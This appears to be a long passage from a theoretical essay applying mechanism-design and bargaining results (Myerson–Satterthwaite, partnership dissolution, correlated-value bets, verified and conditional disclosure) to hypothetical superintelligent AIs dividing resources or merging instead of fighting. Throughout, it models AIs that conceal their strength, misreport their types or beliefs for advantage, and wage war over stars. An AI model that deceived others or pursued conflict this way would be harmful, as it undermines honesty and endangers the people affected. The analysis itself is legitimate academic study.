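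When one AI is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes a 64–36 split about 69% of the time and an equal split the rest of the time. On average, the strong AI still gets about 0.60. It accepts 0.64 because it can't do better by fighting. If the mediator proposes an equal split, the strong AI can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that the opponent is weak is 5/12, which makes war worth exactly 0.5, so the strong AI gains nothing by refusing.

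Direct talks don't allow this kind of concealment. A weak AI that admits its weakness to a strong opponent gets only 0.36, so it has a stronger motive to lie, and deterring it requires a greater risk of war. In the best equilibrium with honest direct talks, the chance of war is about 21% instead of 14%. Hörner and colleagues show that equilibria in which the parties sometimes lie can't match the mediator either. In this example, however, the mediator's advantage disappears if war destroys less than a sixth of the prize.

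The mediator also has to be willing to end the talks. When both AIs report that they are strong, the mediator knows that each would prefer an equal split, worth 0.5, to a war, worth 0.4. It must still end the talks 4/7 of the time, because otherwise every weak AI would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues warn that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

Two AIs could write a mediating program together if both could verify that it would keep their secrets and end the talks when its rules required. If they can bind themselves to a successor before they learn its terms, they don't need a mediator, because the binding agreement serves as an arbitrator. The chance of war is 1/7 in either case.

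### Would superintelligences simply predict the winner?

If superintelligences could predict the result of a war, they might split the prize accordingly and never fight. This argument is partly right. Fearon uses John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. States with the same information might still disagree because a war is too complicated for their analysts to work out, but Fearon counts this as a limit on their rationality, which superintelligences might largely overcome.

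The AIs in the example already know the exact odds for every pair of types. They still can't guarantee peace, because neither knows the other's type or could work it out by thinking harder about the same evidence.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their chances of winning because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse information differently. Better science could reduce all three problems, but facts that the other side controls are harder to predict. An AI can hide weapons, build decoys, or choose its plan of attack at random, so that nobody could deduce the plan from the AI's design.

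One side's ability to predict the other can also become a hidden strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. According to Fearon, the gap arose partly because Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. Japan also knew more about the quality of its own recently reformed army. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by boasting, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. So if B secretly works out that A is weak, A will still bargain as though B were in doubt. B can announce that it knows, but it could say the same if it were only guessing.

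The AIs don't need perfect predictions to guarantee peace, though. If they could establish that any hidden advantage would let a strong AI beat a weak one only 55% of the time, they could guarantee peace whenever war would destroy at least 5% of the prize. This makes the hidden-strength result less robust than Momi's theorem about exchange, which holds however little uncertainty remains. Bester and Wärneryd found that better information about an opponent generally makes peace easier to guarantee if extra strength brings diminishing returns.

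Showing that a large hidden advantage is unlikely helps less. Suppose both AIs see the same forecasts of each other's strength, and each forecast is right 90% of the time. If the forecasts rate both AIs as strong, the AIs can guarantee peace when war would destroy 20% of the prize. But if the forecasts rate both as weak, each still has a 10% chance of being strong. As the first row of the earlier table shows, war would then have to destroy 35% of the prize to make peace certain. When war would destroy 20%, the lowest possible chance of war is about 11%, only slightly below the 14% without any forecasts.

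### Agreeing on all questions of fact

Optimists reply that sufficiently rational agents would eventually agree on all facts, including each other's strength, and would then differ only in their values. If they reached that point, they would have no reason to fight, because when both types are known, there is always a split that both prefer to war.

But not every type of AI has an interest in establishing the facts. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the prize, and that once both strengths are public, the AIs split the prize according to the odds. A weak AI that doesn't yet know its opponent's type can then expect a share of 0.35, compared with about 0.45 under the best mechanism with hidden strength, so it prefers to keep the facts hidden. Openness would raise a strong AI's expected share from 0.52 to 0.65, but the AI needs a way to prove its strength without giving up its advantage. Clifton,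 in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that an AI could disclose its strength on condition that the other commits to an agreement. Clifton also warns that a complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations.

Another suggestion is that the AIs simulate a war, or fight a real one confined to a small part of the universe, and treat the result as binding. A simulation doesn't help if each AI describes its own forces, because a weak AI can claim to be strong. Describing its forces amounts to reporting its type, so the impossibility result still applies.

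A small real war is more promising because it tests the forces themselves. If it had the same odds as a full war and destroyed almost nothing, it would be worth nearly 0.65 to a strong AI and 0.35 to a weak one, which is more than either would get from a full war. But an AI that would lose a full war might win the small one by committing everything it has. A strong AI might also have to reveal the weapon or plan that makes it strong, and the loser would have to honour the result even though it still had forces in reserve.

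## Premises about ownership, utility, beliefs and timing

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to parties that fit its model. Economists have dropped its premises one at a time and found that efficient trade often becomes possible. Two AIs that want to merge would meet some of the conditions that replace those premises much more easily than others.

### Contested assets as shared assets

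Two AIs, A and B, could fight over a star that neither holds yet. Both know that A would win 60% of the time. Leaving aside what the fighting would destroy, war is worth 60% of the star's value to A and 40% of its value to B. They are therefore in the same position as partners who own 60% and 40% of the star.

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows when partners can reach an efficient deal. In its model, each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to it, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Every partner values money linearly and has enough of it to make any payment the rules require. Under these assumptions, equal partners can make an efficient, honest and voluntary deal without a subsidy, whatever the distribution, but a sole owner cannot, even with many potential buyers.

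A sole owner can only be a seller, so it gains by exaggerating how much it values the asset. A partner may end up either selling or buying. If it exaggerates, it gets a better price if it sells its own share but may have to pay more if it buys the other's. These effects cancel out for a partner that expects, on average, to end up with the share it started with. Such a partner needs no reward for honesty and gains the least from the deal.

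Now let each value be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An AI with value *v* has a probability *v* of being the one that values the star more, so the A that gains least has a value of 0.6. As in the proof of the theorem, an AI's average payoff under the efficient rule is a constant plus *v*²/2. The star is worth 2/3 on average to whichever AI values it more. The *v*²/2 terms average 1/6 for each AI, so the two constants add up to 1/3. An AI with share *r* and value *r* would get *r*² by refusing and its constant plus *r*²/2 by taking part. For the least eager A and the least eager B together, the gain from taking part is

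1/3 − (*r*₁² + *r*₂²)/2

An efficient deal is possible whenever this is not negative, which means that *r*₁² + *r*₂² can be at most 2/3.

| A's share | B's share | Combined gain of the least eager types |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.167 |
| 79% | 21% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.073 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.083 |

The first row is the Myerson–Satterthwaite case, with its shortfall of 1/6. A 60–40 claim comfortably passes the test.

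Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that reaches the efficient outcome whenever one is possible. For the 60–40 star, B first pays A 0.05 units of energy to compensate for A's larger claim. Both then submit sealed bids. The higher bidder gets the star and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, an AI with value *v* bids *v*²/2. For example, if the star is worth 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B, they bid 0.32 and 0.125, so A gets the star and pays B 0.195.

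Net of its initial payment, B has received 0.145 for a claim it values at 0.2. B expected to gain about 0.04 when it entered the auction, but against this particular A it is worse off and would now rather have its original claim back. The AIs therefore need a way to make the result binding.

The destruction that war would cause makes the condition easier to meet. If war would destroy a fraction *d* of the star's value, each AI's claim shrinks by that fraction, and the squares of the reduced claims must add up to no more than 2/3. Even if A were certain to win, an efficient deal would be possible if war would destroy at least about 18% of the star's value.

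The AIs should also make the deal before they fight or draw lots. The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to allocate cellular telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues pointed out that the applicants would do better to pool their chances before the draw and then auction the licences among themselves. After the draw, the winner would be a sole owner, and efficient resale would be impossible. An AI that wins a star by a coin toss has the same problem if the other AI might value the star more.

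Shared claims help only if both AIs know the odds of victory. If each AI's strength is private, their claims can add up to more than the whole star. The AIs also need something that works as money.

One AI may also know facts that affect the star's value to both, such as how much usable matter it contains. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys models in which each partner's value depends partly on what the other knows. Unequal shares are the main obstacle to an efficient deal when values are purely private, but in these models unequal information is a major obstacle too.

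### Two assets

A merger would cover many assets, and adding just a second asset can reverse the conclusion about shared ownership. Figueroa and Vasiliki Skreta studied two parties and two different assets. Each party privately knows how much it values each asset alone and the two together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

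| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Efficient trade is impossible | Possible for some distributions of values |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions, if owning both can be worse than owning one | Efficient trade is impossible |

Suppose AI A owns a power station and AI B owns a data centre that needs the power. If either AI values the pair at more than the highest price the two owners could demand for the separate parts, it can pay for both and still gain. Efficient trade is possible if strong complementarity of this kind is likely enough.

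If the assets are substitutes, a buyer gets less from a second one than from its first. The mechanism must still satisfy an owner that places the highest possible value on what it already has, and the gains from trade can't cover what that requires. If the assets are identical, however, each AI's private information is a single number, and split ownership can allow efficient trade even between substitutes.

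The other favourable case, in which one party owns both substitutes, applies only if owning both assets can be worse than owning just one, for example because of upkeep costs or debts. An AI that could switch off or abandon an unwanted asset at no cost would not meet this condition.

The complementary case seems more relevant to most of a merger. Two AIs with separate industrial bases might own parts that work much better together. Distant galaxies probably have little effect on each other's value, so they fall between complements and substitutes.

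### What could serve as money

The theorem assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that every unit of money is worth the same. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) dropped this assumption and found that efficient trade is often possible.

Their simplest example involves a star and energy. Suppose *m* units of energy are worth *m* to an AI without the star and (1 + *θ*)*m* to an AI with it. Each AI privately knows its own *θ*, which lies between 0 and 1. A starts with the star and 60 units of energy, and B starts with 40 units. They hold a lottery in which the winner takes the star and all the energy, and A wins with probability 0.6.

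A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100(1 + *θ*), which equals the 60(1 + *θ*) it started with. B's is 0.4 × 100(1 + *θ*), or 40(1 + *θ*), which is at least its initial 40. Neither AI reports anything, so neither can lie. The result is efficient because energy is more useful to whoever has the star, so the star and the energy should go to the same AI.

The same kind of winner-takes-all lottery was inefficient for the two galaxies. There, each AI's value for one galaxy didn't depend on whether it had the other, so the AIs gained by dividing them. In this example, A also gains nothing from the deal. If some types of B don't value the star at all, any better odds for A would be unacceptable to those types.

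The general result covers any *normal* good, meaning one that a party would pay more for if it were richer. Suppose two AIs are equally well off and value the star equally. They have nothing to gain from trade under quasi-linear utility, but if the star is a normal good, both may prefer a lottery in which the winner gets the star and some extra energy. These additional gains arise when the two values are close together, which is where the gains from trade in the Myerson–Satterthwaite model are too small to fund the incentives needed for honest reporting.

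Garratt and Pycia prove that efficient trade is possible for every initial division of money except one, provided that the parties' private information doesn't affect their utilities too much. The permitted effect depends on the utility functions and shrinks as they approach the quasi-linear case. An earlier draft, Garratt and Pycia (2014), sketches how the deal depends on the seller's wealth. If A starts with plenty of energy, it is efficient for A to keep the star. If A has very little, a sale at a fixed price can suit every type. The terms must depend on what the AIs report only in the intermediate cases. In general, honesty in these mechanisms is best only on average, so the AIs still need reliable beliefs about each other.

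Diminishing returns can also help when the asset is divisible. Suppose A holds one unit of fuel. Each AI privately values its first drop at a rate between 2 and 3 per unit, with every rate equally likely, and this rate falls by *k* over a full unit. Both value energy linearly. Krishna and Perry's test shows that efficient trade is possible if *k* is at least about 1.71. If *k* is 2, the mechanism has an average surplus of about 0.06 units of energy. If *k* is 1.5, it has an average deficit of about 0.04 units, even though the efficient transfer is always at least a sixth of A's fuel.

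*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) describes a similar division for continuous quantities in general. McAfee (1991) identified exactly when efficient exchange is possible.

Whether AIs can use these results depends on their goals. An AI that maximizes paperclips and another that maximizes thumbtacks may each value every additional unit of energy equally, so energy could serve as money between them even though their goals have nothing in common. But the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem then applies to them in full. AIs with diminishing returns, or with assets that make their energy more productive, have a better chance of trading efficiently.

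Some pairs of AIs may have nothing that works as money. An AI that only wants to keep one planet undisturbed has little use for extra energy, and a merger that hands over everything leaves no separate stock of energy to use as money. The AIs could still transfer chances of controlling everything. If total control is worth 1 to each AI and no control is worth 0, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A always lowers B's expected utility by 0.01 and raises A's by 0.01. But probabilities can't go below 0 or add up to more than 1, which limits how much the AIs can transfer. The same limit made the rule for efficient compromises that Börgers and Postl considered fail.

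### Gaps between possible values

Myerson and Satterthwaite pointed out that their theorem can fail when some values are impossible. In their example, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. The parties trade at a price of 2 if both are willing.

Trade then happens only when the seller values the object at 1 and the buyer values it at 3, which is also the only case in which trade is efficient. Each side gains 1. A seller that values the object at 1 could claim to value it at 4, but it would only lose the sale.

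The deal is no longer perfectly efficient if the seller can have any value from 1 to 4 and the buyer any value from 0 to 3, however unlikely the intermediate values are. A seller with a value of 2.2 should trade with a buyer whose value is 2.5, but the price of 2 is too low for the seller.

A different mechanism can't fix this without a subsidy. An efficient mechanism must let a seller with a value of 2.99 sell to a buyer with a value of 3, and must give that seller at least 2.99 on average for each sale. A seller with a value of 1 can pretend its value is 2.99, so it must receive nearly as much. Similarly, a buyer with a value of 3 can pretend its value is just above 1, so it can't be charged much more than 1. The mechanism is therefore about 2 short whenever a seller with a value of 1 trades with a buyer with a value of 3, which happens about a quarter of the time. As soon as intermediate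 values become possible, the average subsidy required for perfect efficiency jumps from 0 to about 0.5, the entire expected gain from trade.

However, the fixed price of 2 still works almost as well as before. If each value has a 1% chance of being drawn uniformly from its interval and a 99% chance of being at one of the two ends, this price loses only about 0.3% of the possible gains. The theorem rules out perfect efficiency here but gives little information about the size of the loss.

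Efficient trade can require a subsidy even when each party has only a few possible values. In Myerson's example with values of 0 or 80 for A and 20 or 100 for B, the mediator had to supply 5 units of energy. Othman and Sandholm (2009), in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, searched for mechanisms by computer to see how often this problem arises when values are discrete. It usually arose when there were many possible values. With more realistic sets of values, efficient trade without a subsidy was possible surprisingly often, and any subsidy needed was relatively small.

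Two AIs might have a short list of possible types if, for example, everyone knew that a developer had given A one of two published sets of goals. But uncertainty about how well the training worked would fill in some of the gaps between those types, as would private estimates of what a star contains or how many resources a war would consume, which can take almost any value. The AIs are therefore unlikely to satisfy the exact condition, although they may come close enough for a fixed price to lose very little.

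### Values that are correlated

The theorem also assumes that A's and B's values are independent. Two AIs that assess stars in similar ways would probably have correlated values, because a star that is rich in useful matter would be worth more to both.

Suppose that Myerson's values are now both high or both low 80% of the time. The AIs trade at a price of 80 if both values are high, 20 if both are low, and 50 if A's is low and B's is high. They don't trade if A's value is 80 and B's is 20. An A with a value of 0 expects to earn 26 by being honest. If it claims a value of 80, it can sell only when B's value is 100, which now happens just 20% of the time, so it expects 16. B's incentives are the same. Efficient trade therefore needs no subsidy, and this remains true as long as the values match at least 60% of the time.

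The problem is harder if the values usually move in opposite directions, perhaps because a star that is close to one AI is far from the other. Suppose that 80% of the time, either A's value is 80 and B's is 20, or A's is 0 and B's is 100. With the same prices, an A with a value of 0 would earn 44 by being honest and 64 by claiming a value of 80.

Side bets can remove this temptation. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed how an auctioneer can use lotteries to exploit what bidders know about each other. In the example, if A reports a value of 80, it must also accept a bet on B's report. A receives 7 if B reports 20 and pays 28 if B reports 100. If A's value really is 80, it wins the bet 80% of the time and breaks even on average. If A's value is 0, it would win only 20% of the time and lose 21 on average, more than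 the 20 it would gain by lying. A similar bet keeps B honest.

The two AIs can't run this scheme by themselves, because when A reports 80 and B reports 20, both win their bets and someone else has to pay them 14 in total. An outside banker would break even over time, because it collects 28 whenever only one of the AIs makes such a bet. Without a banker, no set of payments between the two AIs can make efficient trade both honest and voluntary in this example.

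Budget balance is generally difficult with two parties. In *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, Kosenok and Severinov (2008) proved that two conditions on the correlation between types are necessary and sufficient for every rule with a non-negative expected surplus to be implementable with voluntary participation and no subsidy. One condition comes from Crémer and McLean, and Kosenok and Severinov introduced the other. With three or more parties, almost every pattern of correlation satisfies the new condition, but they don't establish this for two.

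Two parties whose values vary over a continuous range can still bargain efficiently under some conditions, as McAfee and Reny (1992) showed in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*. A change in one party's value must shift the whole distribution of the other's in a consistent direction, and a further technical condition must hold.

Even with a banker, the stakes can become impractically large. The weaker the correlation, the less an honest AI's beliefs differ from a liar's, and the larger the bet needed to tell them apart.

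| How often the values move in opposite directions | Smallest amount A must risk in the bet |
|---|---|
| 80% | 27 |
| 51% | 140 |
| 50.1% | 1,265 |

The star is never worth more than 100 in this example, so the last two bets put far more at stake than the trade itself. An AI can't bet more than it owns, and one that dislikes risk would need compensation for taking part. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Robert showed that full extraction of the surplus fails if the bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse.

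The bets also require exact agreement about the probabilities. If an A with a value of 80 thinks it will win the bet 75% of the time instead of 80%, it expects to lose 1.75. Since it makes no profit on the sale of the star, it will refuse to take part.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006) raised a more fundamental objection in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*. Crémer and McLean's method works for almost all common priors over a fixed, finite set of types, but in those models a party's preferences can be inferred from its beliefs about others. In the example, only an A with a value of 80 thinks that B probably has a value of 20. If two types of A had the same beliefs about B but valued the star differently, no bet on B's report could separate them. Heifetz and Neeman showed that when the family of possible priors is broad enough to include such cases, full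 extraction is no longer the normal result.

Two AIs with complicated histories probably have types of this kind. One AI could learn something about its own goals or costs without learning anything new about the other. Shared training data might make their types correlated, but it wouldn't ensure that every difference in an AI's values came with a different belief about the other AI.

Correlation also seems to help little when the hidden information is about what each party would get without a deal. Lang (2022) studied bargaining between two parties who both know that disagreement is inefficient, where the only private information is each party's payoff from disagreement. If the Pareto frontier is a straight line, as when two risk-neutral AIs divide a prize, the outcome of an efficient mechanism can't depend on those payoffs, even if they are correlated. If the frontier is curved, this remains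 true when the payoffs are independent or when one party has at most two possible types. For two AIs with private costs of war, side bets therefore couldn't produce a deal that guarantees peace and gives more to the AI with the lower cost.

### Different beliefs about the world

In the bets discussed so far, the AIs share a prior and differ only in what they have observed. If their priors differ, an efficient successor must itself act partly as a bet between them. This is why, in the earlier result of Critch and Russell, the successor shifts weight towards the party whose predictions come true.

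Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the rule for two players who jointly build a machine. At each step, the machine should use each player's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that player. It should weight the results in proportion to

*w*ⱼ × the probability that player *j* gave to the machine's observations so far, given its actions

Here *w*ⱼ is player *j*'s initial weight. If both players assign the same probability to every observation, the ratio between their weights never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

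Critch illustrates the rule with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. An even split would give each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27.

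No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both players. If its weights are close to equal, it always splits the cake. If they are far enough apart, it gives at least one of them no more than 20 on average. Under Critch's rule with equal initial weights, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's when the cake looks red, and Bob's becomes nine times Alice's when it looks green.

The rule assumes that the players have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. If the players have to report their beliefs, Alice can gain by lying. Suppose she says that red and green are equally likely. When the cake looks red, her weight is only five times Bob's, but she still gets the whole cake. When it looks green, Bob's weight is less than twice hers, so the robot splits the cake. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects only 18 by his own beliefs, less than he would get from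 an even split.

An AI that negotiates over a successor therefore has to consider both how to present its values and how its stated beliefs will affect future weights. It might understate its confidence so that it loses less if its prediction is wrong. Critch also notes that players may distort their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's choices affect them, or overstate what they could get without a deal. The paper leaves the design of a procedure that elicits honest reports to future work, and points to Hurwicz, Myerson and Satterthwaite as a starting point.

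Superintelligent AIs might avoid some of this by sharing evidence until they agree, but an AI may want something in return for its evidence. If Bob has made observations that Alice hasn't, she may accept a lower weight in exchange for them. Critch treats this trade in information as another unsolved problem. Bob would also have to convince Alice that what he told her was true.

A difference in beliefs can make a merger more attractive, as it does for Alice and Bob, because each expects to win a bet on the disagreement. But the successor can settle such a bet only if it observes the relevant event. If A and B disagree about who would win a war between them and then merge peacefully, the successor will never learn which of them was right.

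### Signing before the types are known

The theorem also depends on the parties knowing their types before they decide whether to take part. If they sign earlier, a deal only has to be acceptable to each party on average across their possible types, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism then allows efficient trade without a subsidy.

In the earlier example, A owns the star, and each AI's value for it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6. If the AIs sign before either knows its value, they can add a fixed payment that gives each an expected gain of 1/12, so both would accept.

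After the AIs learn their values, A would expect to lose from the agreement if it valued the star at more than about 0.59, and B would if it valued the star at less than about 0.41. Each AI therefore has about a 41% chance of wanting to withdraw, so the agreement must be binding before they learn their values.

Early agreement also solves the problem of hidden strength. Before either AI knows whether it is strong, each expects to win half the time, so both prefer an equal split to any war that would destroy something. An AI that later learns it is strong may regret the agreement.

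An AI that is ready to negotiate over its goals presumably already knows what they are, and it may also know a good deal about its own strength. By then it is too late for an agreement that treats both as unknown, so it is hard to say who could sign one.

The AIs' builders could act earlier. Critch considers two nations or companies that must decide whether to build a powerful AI together instead of competing. If they agreed on a joint system before they knew which of them would succeed first, neither would have to reveal the strength of an AI that didn't yet exist. But the builders would still have private information, such as their own objectives and how their research is going. They would also need to ensure that any AI they built separately would honour the agreement.

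AIs that already know their goals could still make agreements about things they haven't yet discovered. Before surveying a distant galaxy, for example, two AIs could agree on a rule for deciding who will use each star in it. Bargaining over their current values and weapons would be as hard as before, but new private information would no longer make it harder. This gives AIs a reason to settle such matters soon after they meet.

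Even this requires the AIs to be equally ignorant. An AI that has secretly surveyed the galaxy can sign only when the terms favour it, so the other AI should be suspicious of its willingness to sign. It may be harder for an AI to prove that it has not made a survey than to prove what a survey found, because it would have to account for everything it could have observed.

An AI might also behave as though it had signed early. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned its situation. A strong AI of this kind might accept an equal split because it would have agreed to one before it knew it was strong.

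This is easier to imagine for strength than for values. An AI that wants paperclips can ask what policy would have produced the most paperclips on average, over all the levels of strength it might have had. To treat its goal as unknown too, it would have to give weight to thumbtacks and other things it doesn't want. The AIs would also need to agree on which facts to disregard and what probabilities to use in their place. Either AI could try to influence both choices to its own advantage, and each would have to verify that the other had reasoned this way.

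Parties can't make up for signing late by negotiating for longer. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere found that parties who bargain over time can eventually complete every worthwhile trade. But as McAfee points out, this doesn't make bargaining any more efficient than the original theorem allows, because losses from delay replace the losses from missed deals.

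## Verified disclosure of values and strength

The impossibility proofs all rely on one type of AI being able to imitate another, because an AI can make any claim about its type without penalty and the other side can't check it. If each AI could prove its type, the mechanism wouldn't have to reward honesty.

Verified disclosure means revealing an AI's type in a form that nobody can fake. It removes the obstacle only if the AIs choose to disclose, and an AI that can prove its type may prefer to keep it private.

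### Why silence can be revealing

Economists usually assume that a party can prove any true statement about its type, whether precise or vague, and can't prove a false one. It can also stay silent.

Suppose everyone knows A's strength, but B's chance of beating A in a war could be 30%, 50% or 70%, all equally likely. The two have agreed that B's share of the prize will equal A's best estimate of that chance. If every type of B stayed silent, A's estimate would be 50%, so a B with a 70% chance would prove its strength to get 70% of the prize. Silence would then mean that B's chance was 30% or 50%. A's estimate would fall to 40%, and a B with a 50% chance would prove its strength too. Only a B with a 30% chance would gain nothing from disclosure, so A could infer that chance from B's silence.

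This process is called unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom established it in 1981. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give the two conditions behind the result. The informed party must always want a higher response from the other side, and the other side must be able to adjust its response finely. When both conditions hold, the other side learns all of the informed party's private information in every equilibrium.

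Unraveling would also settle the earlier case of strong and weak AIs, if they could prove their strength without using up resources and had agreed to split the prize according to their odds of winning. A weak AI would prefer that both sides' strength stay hidden, but it couldn't stop a strong one from disclosing its own.

However, Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process can stop partway when the other side doesn't know whether the silent party has any proof. Suppose half of all Bs, whatever their strength, can't prove anything. A silent B might then be strong, so A puts its chance of winning at 45%. The weakest B can now stay silent and be mistaken for a B without proof, which gets it 0.45 of the prize instead of 0.3. A B with a 70% chance of winning and no proof also gets 0.45, so it would rather fight unless war destroyed more than about 36% of the prize.

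Disclosure may also reduce B's payoff. If proof reduces it by 0.15, the strongest type still discloses, but a B with a 50% chance would be left with 0.35. That B does better to stay silent and get 0.4, the average for the two weaker types.

Titova and Zhang show that unraveling can fail when the other side has only a few possible responses. If A can only accept or reject a fixed draft, and accepts whenever it puts B's chance at 50% or more, every type of B can stay silent and get the draft accepted, so the strongest type gains nothing by distinguishing itself.

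### Proof that the other side can exploit

In bargaining, a party that fully discloses its value can lose its whole gain from the trade. Suppose A owns a star that is worth nothing to it, B values the star at somewhere between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and A names a price. If B proves that its value is 0.7, A asks for 0.7, leaving B with no gain. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, identify this as a general reason for unraveling to fail. A party doesn't profit from revealing its type when the other side can adjust its offer to take the whole surplus.

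B can still gain by revealing part of its type. With no disclosure, A asks for 0.5, and half of the worthwhile sales fail. Suppose B instead proves only that its value lies between 0.5 and 1, between 0.25 and 0.5, between 0.125 and 0.25, and so on. In each case, A's most profitable price is the bottom of the range, so B always buys the star. A's average gain rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, and B's rises from 0.125 to about 0.17.

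Whether this happens depends on what A and B expect of each other. Silence by every B is also an equilibrium if A would respond to any proof by charging the highest value consistent with it. Ali and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any result the informed party could achieve by committing in advance to a disclosure policy. The possible results range from full efficiency to no improvement.

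Proof can also expose information unrelated to the bargain. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from a war model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Two countries, A and B, dispute a territory. A's strength is public, but B's army may be strong or weak. With illustrative numbers, a strong B would win a war 70% of the time and a weak B 30%, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 of the territory's value. War is therefore worth 0.6 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one.

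A makes a single offer. B always accepts an offer of 0.6, which leaves A with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves A with 0.8 if B is weak. If B is strong, that offer leads to war, which is worth 0.2 to A. If both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 to A on average, so A makes it, and war follows whenever B is strong.

A strong B could prevent the war by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also find out which of two places is its weak point. A would gain 0.05 from a surprise attack on the weak point, and B would lose 0.15. A would lose 0.1 by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack if it has to guess. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers 0.6 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 0.45. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

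A strong B would have nothing to lose from an inspection if it had no weak point, or if the inspectors could assess the army without learning anything else. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a longer version of the work, cites a condition that helps explain why the weak point matters. Unraveling is certain if there is no cycle of types that would each like to pass for the next. Strength alone creates no cycle, because weak types want to pass for strong ones but not the reverse. The weak point does create one, because a B that is vulnerable in the north would like to pass for one that is vulnerable in the south, and vice versa.

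AIs could face the same difficulty. If an AI can prove something about itself only by revealing all the parameters of a neural network, it may also reveal what an opponent needs to exploit it.

### Disclosure on condition of commitment

A can solve B's problem by committing to terms before the inspection. Suppose B admits the inspectors only if A has committed to give 0.65 to a strong B and 0.25 to a weak one, and not to attack the weak point. Both types of B then get 0.05 more than before, and A's average rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The parties couldn't reach this deal by relying on B's word, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

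DiGiovanni and Clifton turned this idea into a general theorem about *devices*. Once each party knows its type, it submits a device that can examine the other party's device. The device then determines whether to disclose its owner's type and what action its owner will take. The parties have a target in mind, which is a plan of action for every combination of types. In the two-party case, the device that achieves it follows two rules:

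- If the other device matches this one, disclose the owner's type and carry out the plan for the types that both sides have disclosed.
- If it doesn't match, disclose nothing and take the action that leaves the other party worst off.

If each party would disclose only after seeing the other disclose, neither could go first. The devices avoid this deadlock because they can compare themselves with each other before either has disclosed anything.

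The theorem states that such devices can support payoffs in equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some plan produces them when it uses the true types. They are individually rational here if every type of each party expects at least as much as it could secure while the other party tried to minimize its payoff.

These payoffs are equilibria because B gains nothing by submitting a different device. If it does, A's device detects the mismatch, keeps A's type secret and punishes B. Without knowing A's type, B can expect no more than its punishment payoff, and the target payoff is at least that high. Conversely, if a plan gave some type of B less than it could secure under punishment, that type would submit a device that ignored the plan.

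This proof doesn't require incentive compatibility. A weak B would still like a strong B's share, but a device matches only if it discloses its owner's true type. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for parties that can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types. In that setting, the payoffs must also be incentive compatible.

Without this requirement, the devices can reach the efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. In the example of the star that A owns, with both values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the devices can disclose both values, transfer the star whenever B's is higher, and set the price halfway between them. If A's value is 0.4, it gains 0.09 on average. When values were unverifiable, A had to expect a gain of 0.18, but now any gain of zero or more is enough, so the deal needs no subsidy. Similarly, two AIs with hidden strengths could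 split the prize according to their true odds of winning, even if war would destroy far less than the 23% that a guarantee of peace previously required.

These devices work for AIs that already know their own values and strength, unlike agreements that parties sign before they know their types. But the theorem shows only that efficient deals are among the equilibria. There are usually many equilibria, and the parties must settle on the same one. Individual rationality is also a weaker standard than it may sound, because it compares the deal with the worst that the other party could do, which may be much worse than being left alone. A deal that one AI accepts only because of a threat can therefore count as individually rational.

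The result depends on withholding the owners' types from a deviator. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose their owners' types unconditionally and punish anyone who doesn't do the same. A deviator can use what it learns from such a device to soften its punishment, so these devices support fewer outcomes.

The 2022 version also has a table comparing conditional disclosure with weaker abilities. The table covers deals that are feasible and individually rational, and every row assumes that the AIs can make binding commitments conditional on each other's commitments.

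| What the AIs can prove | When they can reach a given deal |
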